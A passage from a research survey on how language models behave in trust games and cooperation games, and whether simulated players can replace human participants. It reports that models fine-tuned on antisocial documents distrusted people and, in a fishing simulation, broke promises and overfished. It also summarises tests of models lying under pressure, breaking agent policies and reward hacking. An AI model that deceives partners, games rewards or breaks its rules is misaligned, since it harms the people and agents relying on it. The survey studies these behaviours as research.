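These experiments changed the description of the opponent but not the model. *Social Priors*, from October 2026, also changed the model. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI assistants, then tested how the copies treated different players.

They started from 1,625 scenarios based on published usage reports, such as a researcher using an assistant to survey a field. For each document outline, another model wrote four versions with the same task, setting and genre but different motives. In the prosocial version, the researcher wants to make findings accessible to others, while in the antisocial version, they leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders. The other two motives were legitimate self-interest and simply finishing the task. They trained each copy on more than 12,000 documents with one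 of the four motives and repeated the training three times per motive.

The copies then played the trustor in the trust game. Some saw a record of ten exchanges between the other player and earlier partners, in which the player had either returned a lot or exploited them. In another version, a random device with the same record determined how much came back. The table shows the average amount they sent, out of $10.

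| Other player and record | Original model | Prosocial copy | Antisocial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $6.21 | $8.6 | $7.26 |
| User of AI assistants, generous | $5.99 | $8.6 | $3.66 |
| Random device, generous | $5.13 | $8.9 | $8.98 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.93 | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.64 | $5.4 | $7.19 |

After an exploitative record, the antisocial copy sent $7.11 more when a device decided the return than when a person did. Both versions displayed the same past returns, and any money that didn't come back went to the other participant. The gap therefore can't be explained by different evidence about past returns or by a simple wish to give that participant more or less. The original model sent nearly the same amount in both cases, so the distinction came from the training.

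The antisocial copy also distrusted some people more than others. When the other player had a generous record, the copy sent about half as much to a user of AI assistants, the group its training documents had described, as to a person with no such label.

However, the $7.19 is hard to justify as an investment, since the device had returned little in ten exchanges. The copy may have attributed the device's record to bad luck and the person's to bad character. Oddly, the prosocial copy also sent nothing to a person after three exploitative exchanges but $4.3 after ten, although ten exchanges are stronger grounds for caution.

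### When expectations and transfers disagree

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much it expected to get back if it sent all $10. The next table compares those expectations with the amounts it sent to players with no record.

| Other player | Original model expects | Original model sends | Antisocial copy expects | Antisocial copy sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $11.30 | $1.54 | $9.73 | $3.47 |
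| User of AI assistants | $10.60 | $0.42 | $7.04 | $3.01 |
| AI agent | $14.48 | $1.04 | $8.83 | $5.29 |

The antisocial training lowered the return the model expected from every kind of player but raised the amount it sent to all of them. A player who wanted only money would send everything if it believed the original model's forecasts and nothing if it believed the antisocial copy's. The original model also expected AI agents to return more than people would but sent agents slightly less, so anyone who inferred its expectations from the amounts it sent would get that order wrong.

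The two trained copies also sent different amounts despite similar expectations when the other player, a user of AI assistants, had a generous record. Both expected about $15 back, but the prosocial copy sent more than twice as much as the antisocial one.

Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured expectations. They gave the model five ranges of possible returns and averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability of each answer. If the ranges evenly cover $0 to $30, a model that gave each range equal probability would score $15, so some of the high expectations could reflect uncertainty. Uncertainty doesn't explain why transfers rose as expectations fell.

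### What caused the distrust, and did it replicate?

The antisocial documents might have taught the model that AI assistants help with bad behaviour, as well as that users have bad motives. To check, the researchers regenerated the documents without descriptions of how assistants behave. The copy trained on these still sent far less to a person with an exploitative record ($2.09) than to a device with one ($9.35). A copy trained on text about misaligned AI sent little to either ($0.71 and $1.19). The gap therefore seems to come from reading about people's motives.

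The researchers repeated the experiments with a second open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and report that virtually all their main results replicated. In the trust game, several important details did not:

- Antisocial OLMo sent a stranger $1.1, less than the original OLMo's $2.3. Antisocial Qwen had sent more than its original.
- Without a record, the prosocial OLMo expected slightly less back than the antisocial one ($12.6 against $13.2), yet it sent more.
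- After an exploitative record, antisocial OLMo did send more to a device than to a person, but the gap was only $2.0 ($3.5 against $1.5). The prosocial OLMo sent the device even more, $6.5, whereas in Qwen the antisocial copy had sent it the most.

Results from two models therefore support the claim that antisocial training makes a model warier of people than of devices. The size of the effect may be specific to Qwen, as may the finding that antisocial copies trust a bad device more than prosocial copies do.

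The same copies also behaved differently towards other AI agents. In a fishing simulation, five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they left each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so they could take 10 tons each forever. Groups of five agents based on the original Qwen lasted all 12 months in every run. With one antisocial agent among four originals, none of the 15 groups lasted 12 months, and the average was 3.7. The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons in the first month and usually broke its promises to limit its catch. With one prosocial agent instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted all 12 months.

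With OLMo, one antisocial agent again ruined every group, but only 7 of 15 groups with a prosocial agent survived. The original OLMo managed the lake successfully in only 3 of 5 runs, so the failures of the groups with trained agents are harder to attribute to the training.

### Does a result for one model hold for another?

All the Qwen copies share the same original training. If further training can change how they treat people this much, models with a shared origin won't necessarily play alike, and models from different developers have even less in common.

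Affonso's April 2026 comparison of 25 models suggests that how similarly models behave depends on the type of game. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, while coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, and scores for competitiveness in auctions and similar games from 0.28 to 0.38. Disagreement between models, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), was only 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth.

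Models with similar scores can still make different moves. The index of strategic depth averages over several games, including the beauty contest. In Kim's version of that game, the models' median guesses against AI opponents ranged from 0 to 50. Some of those models were older than any that Affonso tested, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 differed by 9 points.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of similarity between models in a competitive game, rock-paper-scissors. They fitted short programs to each player's moves, and the programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's models almost equally well. The program for gpt-oss-120b did not transfer as well, and the program for people predicted the language models poorly. A researcher could therefore learn something about how GPT-5.1 plays this game by studying Gemini, but less by studying gpt-oss-120b,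 an open model from the same developer as GPT-5.1.

In cooperative games, even a newer version of the same model can be a bad stand-in. Affonso's results for three product lines show this:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano (GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| Google Gemini Flash (2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

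These comparisons are fairly reliable because all eight models faced the same kinds of opponents and played several times in each combination. But Affonso exaggerates when warning that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The defection rate roughly doubles, from about 50% to 94%. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

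Affonso also found that Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four larger models about 70%. This gap is less certain because the two groups did not face the same opponents.

Knowing a model's developer sometimes helps predict how it will behave. The four larger Anthropic models cooperated at nearly the same rate, from 69.0% to 71.5%, and their written reasoning was also similar. Cooperation rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. When Affonso left Anthropic out of the comparison of written reasoning, models from the same developer reasoned no more alike than models from different ones.

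Average cooperation rates also don't show how a model reacts to its partner. The next table gives how often four models cooperated, depending on the opponent's previous move.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Llama cooperates slightly more after the other player defects, but Claude and Gemini stop cooperating almost at once, so Llama's response to defection is a poor guide to theirs.

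### Can one model predict another?

A model could predict another's choices even if it would choose differently itself. There are few direct tests of this in games, and most use copies of one model, such as GPT-4o in Cao and colleagues' number game and Claude Sonnet 4 in Lin and Hou's poker games.

Researchers have begun to study how to predict the decisions of unfamiliar agents. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) addresses predicting an agent's decisions from a short history, motivated by markets where AI agents bargain in words. One of its predictors is a prompted language model.

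*Looking Inward* (2024), an early test outside games, trained some models to predict their own behaviour and others to predict a different model's. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 70B predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, even though the other models had trained on examples of the same behaviour. This suggests that a model may have information about itself that another model can't learn from examples of its behaviour.

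In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found almost no such advantage in twelve newer models that had not been specially trained to predict themselves. They used nine tests of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent. For each model, they predicted how often a behaviour would occur in different conditions, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The first three rows below are for models that had seen the exact test questions.

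| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The third row benefits from averaging, which cancels out some of the errors of individual models. Even without averaging, a model's answers about itself predicted other models nearly as well as they predicted the model that gave them, with a correlation only 0.02 lower.

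Blandfort and Pawar also had Claude Sonnet 4 predict a target model's behaviour from a record of how the target had behaved in other conditions. Claude's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the target's actual behaviour, compared with 0.19 when the target models predicted their own behaviour from the same record. One model can therefore predict another to some extent, mostly from the other's record and from how AI assistants tend to behave.

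How well one model can stand in for another varied greatly between tests. On a test of reward hacking, where models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, a model's behaviour correlated at 0.89 with the average behaviour of other models. On a test of whether agents break the policies they have to follow, the correlation was −0.09. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation in such agent tests is specific to the model, compared with 4% in a test of which subjects a model finds hard.

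Affonso's results suggest a similar divide between games, so a forecasting test should include both kinds. Researchers could tell the forecasting model who its opponent is, show it a short record of the opponent's play, and compare its forecast with what it would do itself and with what other models do on average. Claude Opus 4.6 might do well in an auction by assuming that GPT-5 Nano bids the way Opus does. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same assumption would lead Opus to expect GPT-5 Nano to cooperate about 70% of the time, when it cooperates less than 2% of the time.

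## When can simulated players replace human participants?

Simulated players can help researchers plan experiments on trust and cooperation, but they can't yet replace human participants. Models often choose as a typical person might, but their choices vary much less than people's do, and they fail to reproduce many well-established effects. Researchers can trust a simulation only for the kinds of game in which someone has checked it against people.

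### What simulation offers

The most obvious advantage of simulated players is their low cost. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) put 6,588 simulated participants through twelve reconstructed experiments. Depending on the model and on how the prompt described the participants, each full run cost between $0.20 and $10.37, which is less than a fifth of a cent per participant even at the top of that range.

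Simulated players are cheap enough that a team could try fifty versions of a trust game, drop the ones with confusing instructions, and run the best three with people. The team could also explore games that nobody has run, as Cera Palatsi and colleagues did with 320 games. A simulated pilot study doesn't have to be very accurate, because the human experiment will expose most of its mistakes, although the team won't find out if the pilot led them to discard a good design.

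### Passing for one person

The best-known evidence that models behave like people comes from *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly high school and college students, who had played the same games on a classroom platform. Each chatbot played each role 30 times.

The test draws one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the human data, then compares how common each is among people. GPT-4's choice was more common in 45% of comparisons and the person's in 31%, and the rest were ties. By this standard, GPT-4 passed as human more easily than a randomly chosen person would, but GPT-3.5 failed.

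However, the test rewards typical choices. Mei and colleagues point out that a chatbot that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every time. In their prisoner's dilemma, 55% of people defected in the first round. A program that always defects would win when compared with any of the 45% who cooperated and tie otherwise, but a simulation built from it would put the cooperation rate at zero.

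GPT-4 often played like one moderate, generous person. It gave away exactly half every time in the dictator game and usually sent about half in the trust game, where people tended towards one extreme or the other. Mei and colleagues note that running 30 sessions with one chatbot is like asking one person 30 times, so a narrow range of answers is not evidence that the chatbot is unlike a person. But the narrow range is a serious problem for a researcher who treats those sessions as 30 participants.

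Some of the same researchers extended the test to newer chatbots in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 46% of its comparisons, more than any other leading chatbot they tested. But it cooperated in all 50 of its prisoner's dilemmas, and none of the chatbots came close to showing the full range of human choices.

### Why a matching average is not enough

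Suppose everyone in one group sends $5 in the trust game, while in a second group half the players send $10 and half send nothing. Both groups send $5 on average, but a researcher would draw very different conclusions from them.

| | Everyone sends $5 | Half send $10, half send nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $5 | $5 |
| Standard deviation | $0 | $5 |
| Average after a rule that everyone must send at least $3 | $5 | $6.50 |

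If the real population is like the second group and the simulated one is like the first, the simulation will wrongly predict that the new rule has no effect. (The last row assumes that players who already send $3 or more don't change their behaviour.)

If simulated players vary too little, a pilot study that uses them will also underestimate how many people the real experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $1 difference between two groups, a researcher needs about 390 people per group if the standard deviation is $5, but only 16 if it is $1. If the standard deviation is $1 in the simulation but $5 among real people, an experiment with 16 people per group would almost certainly be inconclusive.

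Xie, Liu and colleagues therefore measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far choices would have to move to turn one distribution into another. In the example above it is $5, because every player in the first group would have to send $5 more or $5 less. Across their games, each leading chatbot's choices were more than 20 units from people's, while those of Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 were 4.5 units from each other.

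Simulated participants vary little because they are all the same model with a slightly different prompt or random draw, whereas people have led different lives. If the model gives "$50" a probability of 95%, about 95 of 100 simulated participants will send $50. A higher temperature adds randomness, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the human pattern, in which some people send nothing and others send everything.

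Newer versions of a model can be worse substitutes for human participants because their answers vary less. Xie, Liu and colleagues found that a January 2024 version of GPT-4 gave more concentrated answers than a June 2023 version in every game but one. An old version of GPT-3.5 was the closest to the human population of all the models they tested, probably because its choices were relatively diverse.

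### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

A more direct remedy is to train a model on what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The training text described each participant's whole session, and the model learned to predict only the choices.

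Binz and colleagues held back 10% of participants for testing. When the models' scores are converted to probabilities, Centaur typically gave 64% to the choice a new participant made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for cognitive models designed for each task. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices well when the story around a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, when a task gained a third option, and in logic problems, which its training did not include.

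One test of Centaur used economic games from a study in which people predicted the choices of either a human or an artificial player. People were better at predicting humans, and Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. It therefore seems to resemble a human participant in this task, but also seems poorly suited to predicting AI opponents.

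Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find the experimental designs with the largest effects and to estimate how many participants a study needs. They also say that economic games are not yet a domain in its training data, which focuses on learning and individual decisions. So there is less reason to rely on Centaur for a trust game than for a gambling task.

### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

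Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Suppose someone picks option A for 50 rounds, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and picks B for the next 50. A program that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the same program started with A and played by itself, it would never switch to B.

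Researchers who want a simulated participant need the second ability, because there is no real person whose earlier choices can keep the model on track. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on three tasks without human choices to follow. In a task like the one above, some simulated participants never switched after the better option changed, and the original Llama switched more convincingly than Centaur, although it was worse at prediction. (The comparison data came from a simple learning formula, so this task doesn't show how far either model is from real people.)

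The second task did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, since what they learn will be useful for longer. Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's average score and exploration on the same task resembled people's, so whether Centaur plays like people seems to depend on which features of play one compares. In the third task, a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

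Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. In the four tasks where Centaur predicts choices best, they either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than with the original instructions, but still better than the specialised cognitive models in all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

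The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the remaining text still listed choices and rewards, from which a model could work out much of the task. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict had never received the order to answer "J", and their recorded choices didn't follow it, so ignoring it was a sensible way to predict them. The finding matters most for experiments where the treatment is a change in the instructions. If a model responds little to instructions, simulating such an experiment would wrongly show that the treatment has no effect.

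In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that this work shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the Centaur programme. Critics quoted by Science (2025) noted that Centaur can recall more digits than any person could. Centaur also failed to reproduce human play in the 11–20 game.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs does not show that the underlying process is human-like. Both points are fair, but neither rules out using Centaur in place of human participants. As Namazova and colleagues observe, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Similarly, a simulated participant only needs to make the choices people would make, although without a human-like process there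 is less reason to expect it to do so in a new game.

The strongest evidence for Centaur as a pilot tool comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026). AI agents designed fifty experiments, ran each on 25 simulated Centaur participants and used the results to develop theories of how people choose between two options. The theories could generalise to ten human experiments not used to develop them. The whole run took about 24 hours on one graphics chip. The choices involved no other player, so the success may not carry over to games.

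### How a prompt can create a false effect

A language model continues the text it is given, so every detail of the prompt is a clue about what kind of text that is. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 demanded more as the responder in the ultimatum game when the prompt mentioned the proposer's gender, whichever gender it was. People react to wording too, but a simulation is useful only if it reacts to the same wording in the same way as people do.

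Changes in wording are especially harmful when they coincide with the treatment. George Gui and Olivier Toubia analyse this problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). In a human experiment, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. A prompt leaves most facts about the simulated participant unstated, and the model may fill them in differently depending on the treatment.

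Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people send a smaller share of their money when the stakes rise from $10 to $1,000. The model might associate $10 with students and $1,000 with investors. If its simulated students send 50% and its simulated investors send 70%, whatever the stakes, the simulation will show higher stakes raising the share by 20 percentage points, even though the real effect could be zero. Simulating more participants would make the researcher more confident in this result without correcting the error.

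Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model which variable the experiment randomises and which values it can take. In the example, the prompt would state that the experimenter picks $10 or $1,000 at random, so that the amount is no longer a clue about the participant. The drawback is that human participants usually don't know how the experiment is designed. A model given this information may base its answers on a guess about what the experimenter hopes to find, which is closer to forecasting an experiment than to taking part in one.

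Personas may also exaggerate how much a single trait affects behaviour. A real mathematician's choices can depend on their finances and relationships, but a one-line persona about mathematics gives the model little else to go on. When Mei and colleagues had GPT-4 play a mathematician in the ultimatum game, it was mostly willing to accept $1 out of $100. As a legislator, it mostly demanded $50. Real members of these professions are unlikely to be so uniform. Mannekote and colleagues found that models similarly exaggerated the effects of traits on trust, and that some of the models' stated beliefs did not match the personas' choices.

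Memorisation makes all of these faults harder to detect. If a model's training data described a famous experiment, the model can reproduce the published result and still be useless for an experiment that nobody has written about. Gao and colleagues suspect that this explains some earlier reports of human-like play. Success on a famous game is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace human participants, while failure is stronger evidence that it can't, because memorisation could have helped.

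### Forty-five established findings

Liu, Shang and colleagues tested simulated participants against human findings by rebuilding twelve well-known studies. Four of these involve strategic games: the trust game, the dictator and ultimatum games, the prisoner's dilemma and the beauty contest. From these studies they took 45 hypotheses about human behaviour that later independent research supports. One is that people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

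The study tested ten models with four kinds of prompt. The first gave no information about the participant, the second told the model to act as a human participant, the third added demographic details, and the fourth also added a life story.

The first score measures whether the simulation and the human study reach the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the researchers calculate the probability that an effect is positive, negative or absent, once from the human results (*h*) and once from the simulated ones (*a*). The score is the probability that the two agree:

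*h*₊*a*₊ + *h*₋*a*₋ + *h*₀*a*₀

If the human data make a positive effect 98% likely and the other two outcomes 1% each, and the simulation gives 60%, 10% and 30%, the score is 0.588 + 0.001 + 0.003, or about 0.59. A second score compares effect sizes. It is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if the simulated sizes are unrelated to the human ones.

| | Same conclusion | Same effect size |
|---|---|---|
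| Lowest of the 40 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Highest | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Expected if researchers repeated the human studies | 0.85 | 0.97 |

(Each column's extremes come from different combinations. The last row assumes that the published results are exactly right, so real repeats would probably score somewhat lower.)

Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Of those in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. So only about a quarter of the simulated results were in the right direction and within a factor of two of the human effect.

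Simulated participants exaggerated human effects more often than they understated them. In one study, participants read about a company chairman who knowingly causes a side effect. In the human sample, 82% said the chairman acted intentionally when the side effect was harmful and 23% when it was helpful. The typical simulated figures were 96% and 0%. Models also failed to reproduce one of the most famous findings in psychology, that people prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of lives saved and a risky one when it is described in terms of lives lost. Most of the simulated populations favoured the safe option both times, so memorising a finding evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it.

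Telling a model to act as a human participant did not help on average. It improved the match for 15 hypotheses and worsened it for another 15. Adding demographic details raised the average score slightly, by 0.034, and adding life stories as well made no overall difference.

Drawing each simulated participant at random from the ten models worked better than using most single models, with scores of 0.52 and 0.19. This seems an easy way to add variation, but the mixture's results were still far from the human ones.

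GPT-5 Nano did best on the strategic games, scoring 0.65 with demographic details, even though it hardly trusted or cooperated at all in Affonso's experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 never rose above 0.32. Most of these hypotheses are about differences between conditions, so a model can be far from the human average and still respond to a change in the rules as people do. For example, a fairly selfish player offers more when the other side can refuse, as people do, while a player who always splits evenly offers the same amount either way. By contrast, GPT-4's average in the trust game was near the human one, but it responded only weakly to the possibility of repayment.

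The ten models were mostly small or cheap, so the scores may understate what the largest models of late 2026 can do. But developers' newer models have not moved steadily towards human play in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, so a stronger model would need to be tested before anyone could assume it would score well.

### Do models lack a human correction?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a single explanation for many of these failures. Behavioural economists often describe a human decision as the choice of a perfectly rational player plus a correction, δ. In the ultimatum game, a rational responder accepts any positive offer, but people often refuse less than about 30% of the money, and δ is the gap. Teo proposes that

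human decision = rational baseline + δ

model decision = rational baseline

Teo reasons that δ comes from people's limited ability to calculate, which forces them to use shortcuts. A language model was trained on the solutions to the classic games and can retrieve them, so it doesn't need the shortcuts. If Teo is right, better prompts and larger models won't make simulated players behave like humans, and researchers should instead look for situations where δ is small. Teo expects these to involve anonymous groups rather than identifiable partners.

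Teo's argument fits some results well. When told to maximise profit, o1-mini sent nothing in the trust game, and twelve of the models in Kim's beauty contest typically guessed 0 against AI opponents. But the argument is harder to reconcile with results from games in which a purely self-interested player would give nothing, such as Mei and colleagues' results for GPT-4.

| Decision | Self-interested choice | People | GPT-4 |
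|---|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | Nothing | Many give nothing | Always half |
| First move in a five-round prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 45% cooperate | 92% cooperate |
| Lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game, out of $100 | $1 | Fewer than a fifth would accept $1 | Most often $1, sometimes $50 |

Only the last row partly supports Teo. In the other two, GPT-4 is further from the rational baseline than people are. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 ever gave nothing as the dictator, returned nothing as the trustee or contributed nothing to the public good. These are famous games with well-known solutions, and Teo predicts that a model's δ should be close to zero in such games. Teo's own literature survey lists models as fairer and more cooperative than people. One model cooperated in 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

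Teo could reply that a model's generosity comes from retrieving text about generous people, not from a human correction. That may be true, but Teo would then have to give up the claim that the model's choice equals the baseline. Teo also allows the baseline to vary with the game, so it could already include generosity. This would fit GPT-4 better, but the baseline would then account for much of the human δ that the theory is meant to explain.

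The explanation of δ is doubtful for people too. In a dictator game, anyone can work out that the dictator earns most by keeping everything. People who give money away do so because they care about something besides their own earnings, or about how they appear, not because they miscalculated.

A weaker version of Teo's argument holds, in which models have their own corrections that differ from the human one. GPT-4's choices fit a player who values both players' earnings equally, while people put slightly more weight on their own. Other models' choices are almost purely self-interested. Because these corrections differ between models and change with the prompt, researchers can't measure δ in people once and add it to any model's answers. That would work if every model played the rational baseline, as in Teo's version.

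The gap may also be easier to close than Teo expects, since Jackson and colleagues' fitted trait settings predicted how individual people would play in another game. Teo would call this retrieval as well, but that doesn't matter for a simulation as long as the predictions hold in games the model has never seen.

### How to check a simulation

No single test would catch all of these faults, so a researcher who wants to use simulated players in a new game needs several.

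1. **Preregister the comparison.** Before running anything, the researcher publicly records the model and its version, the temperature, the full prompt, the outcome to compare and how close a match would count as success. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the prompt until the simulation matches human results that are already known. Any tuning should use one group of people and the final test another, as Binz and colleagues did with their held-out participants.

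2. **Compare distributions and effect sizes.** The comparison should include the share of players who send nothing and the share who send everything, as well as the average. It should also include the size of the treatment effect. Comparing two random halves of the human sample with each other shows how close a match is possible, since even people won't match people exactly.

3. **Reword the prompt.** Teo suggests at least five versions with the same meaning. Suppose the treatment raises transfers by $1.20, $1.10, $1.00, $0.10 and −$0.40 in the five versions. The average is $0.60, but the honest conclusion is that the simulation has no stable answer. The researcher can also ask the model to guess the participant's age and income under each treatment. If the guesses differ, the prompt has probably changed more than the intended variable.

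4. **Use an unpublished game.** New payoffs and new names make it harder for the model to rely on a remembered result. Teo recommends searching the main public sources of training data for the game before the test, so that nobody can explain away an awkward result afterwards by claiming that the model had seen it. The new game should resemble the one the researcher cares about, because success in a gambling task says little about trust.

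5. **Keep a human sample.** Passing the first four checks supports the use of one version of one model in similar games. A different treatment could still expose a new fault, and so could an update to the model. The researcher should therefore run at least the most important conditions with people, along with a few that looked unpromising in the simulation. Without those few, nobody would ever find out which good ideas the simulated players had wrongly rejected.
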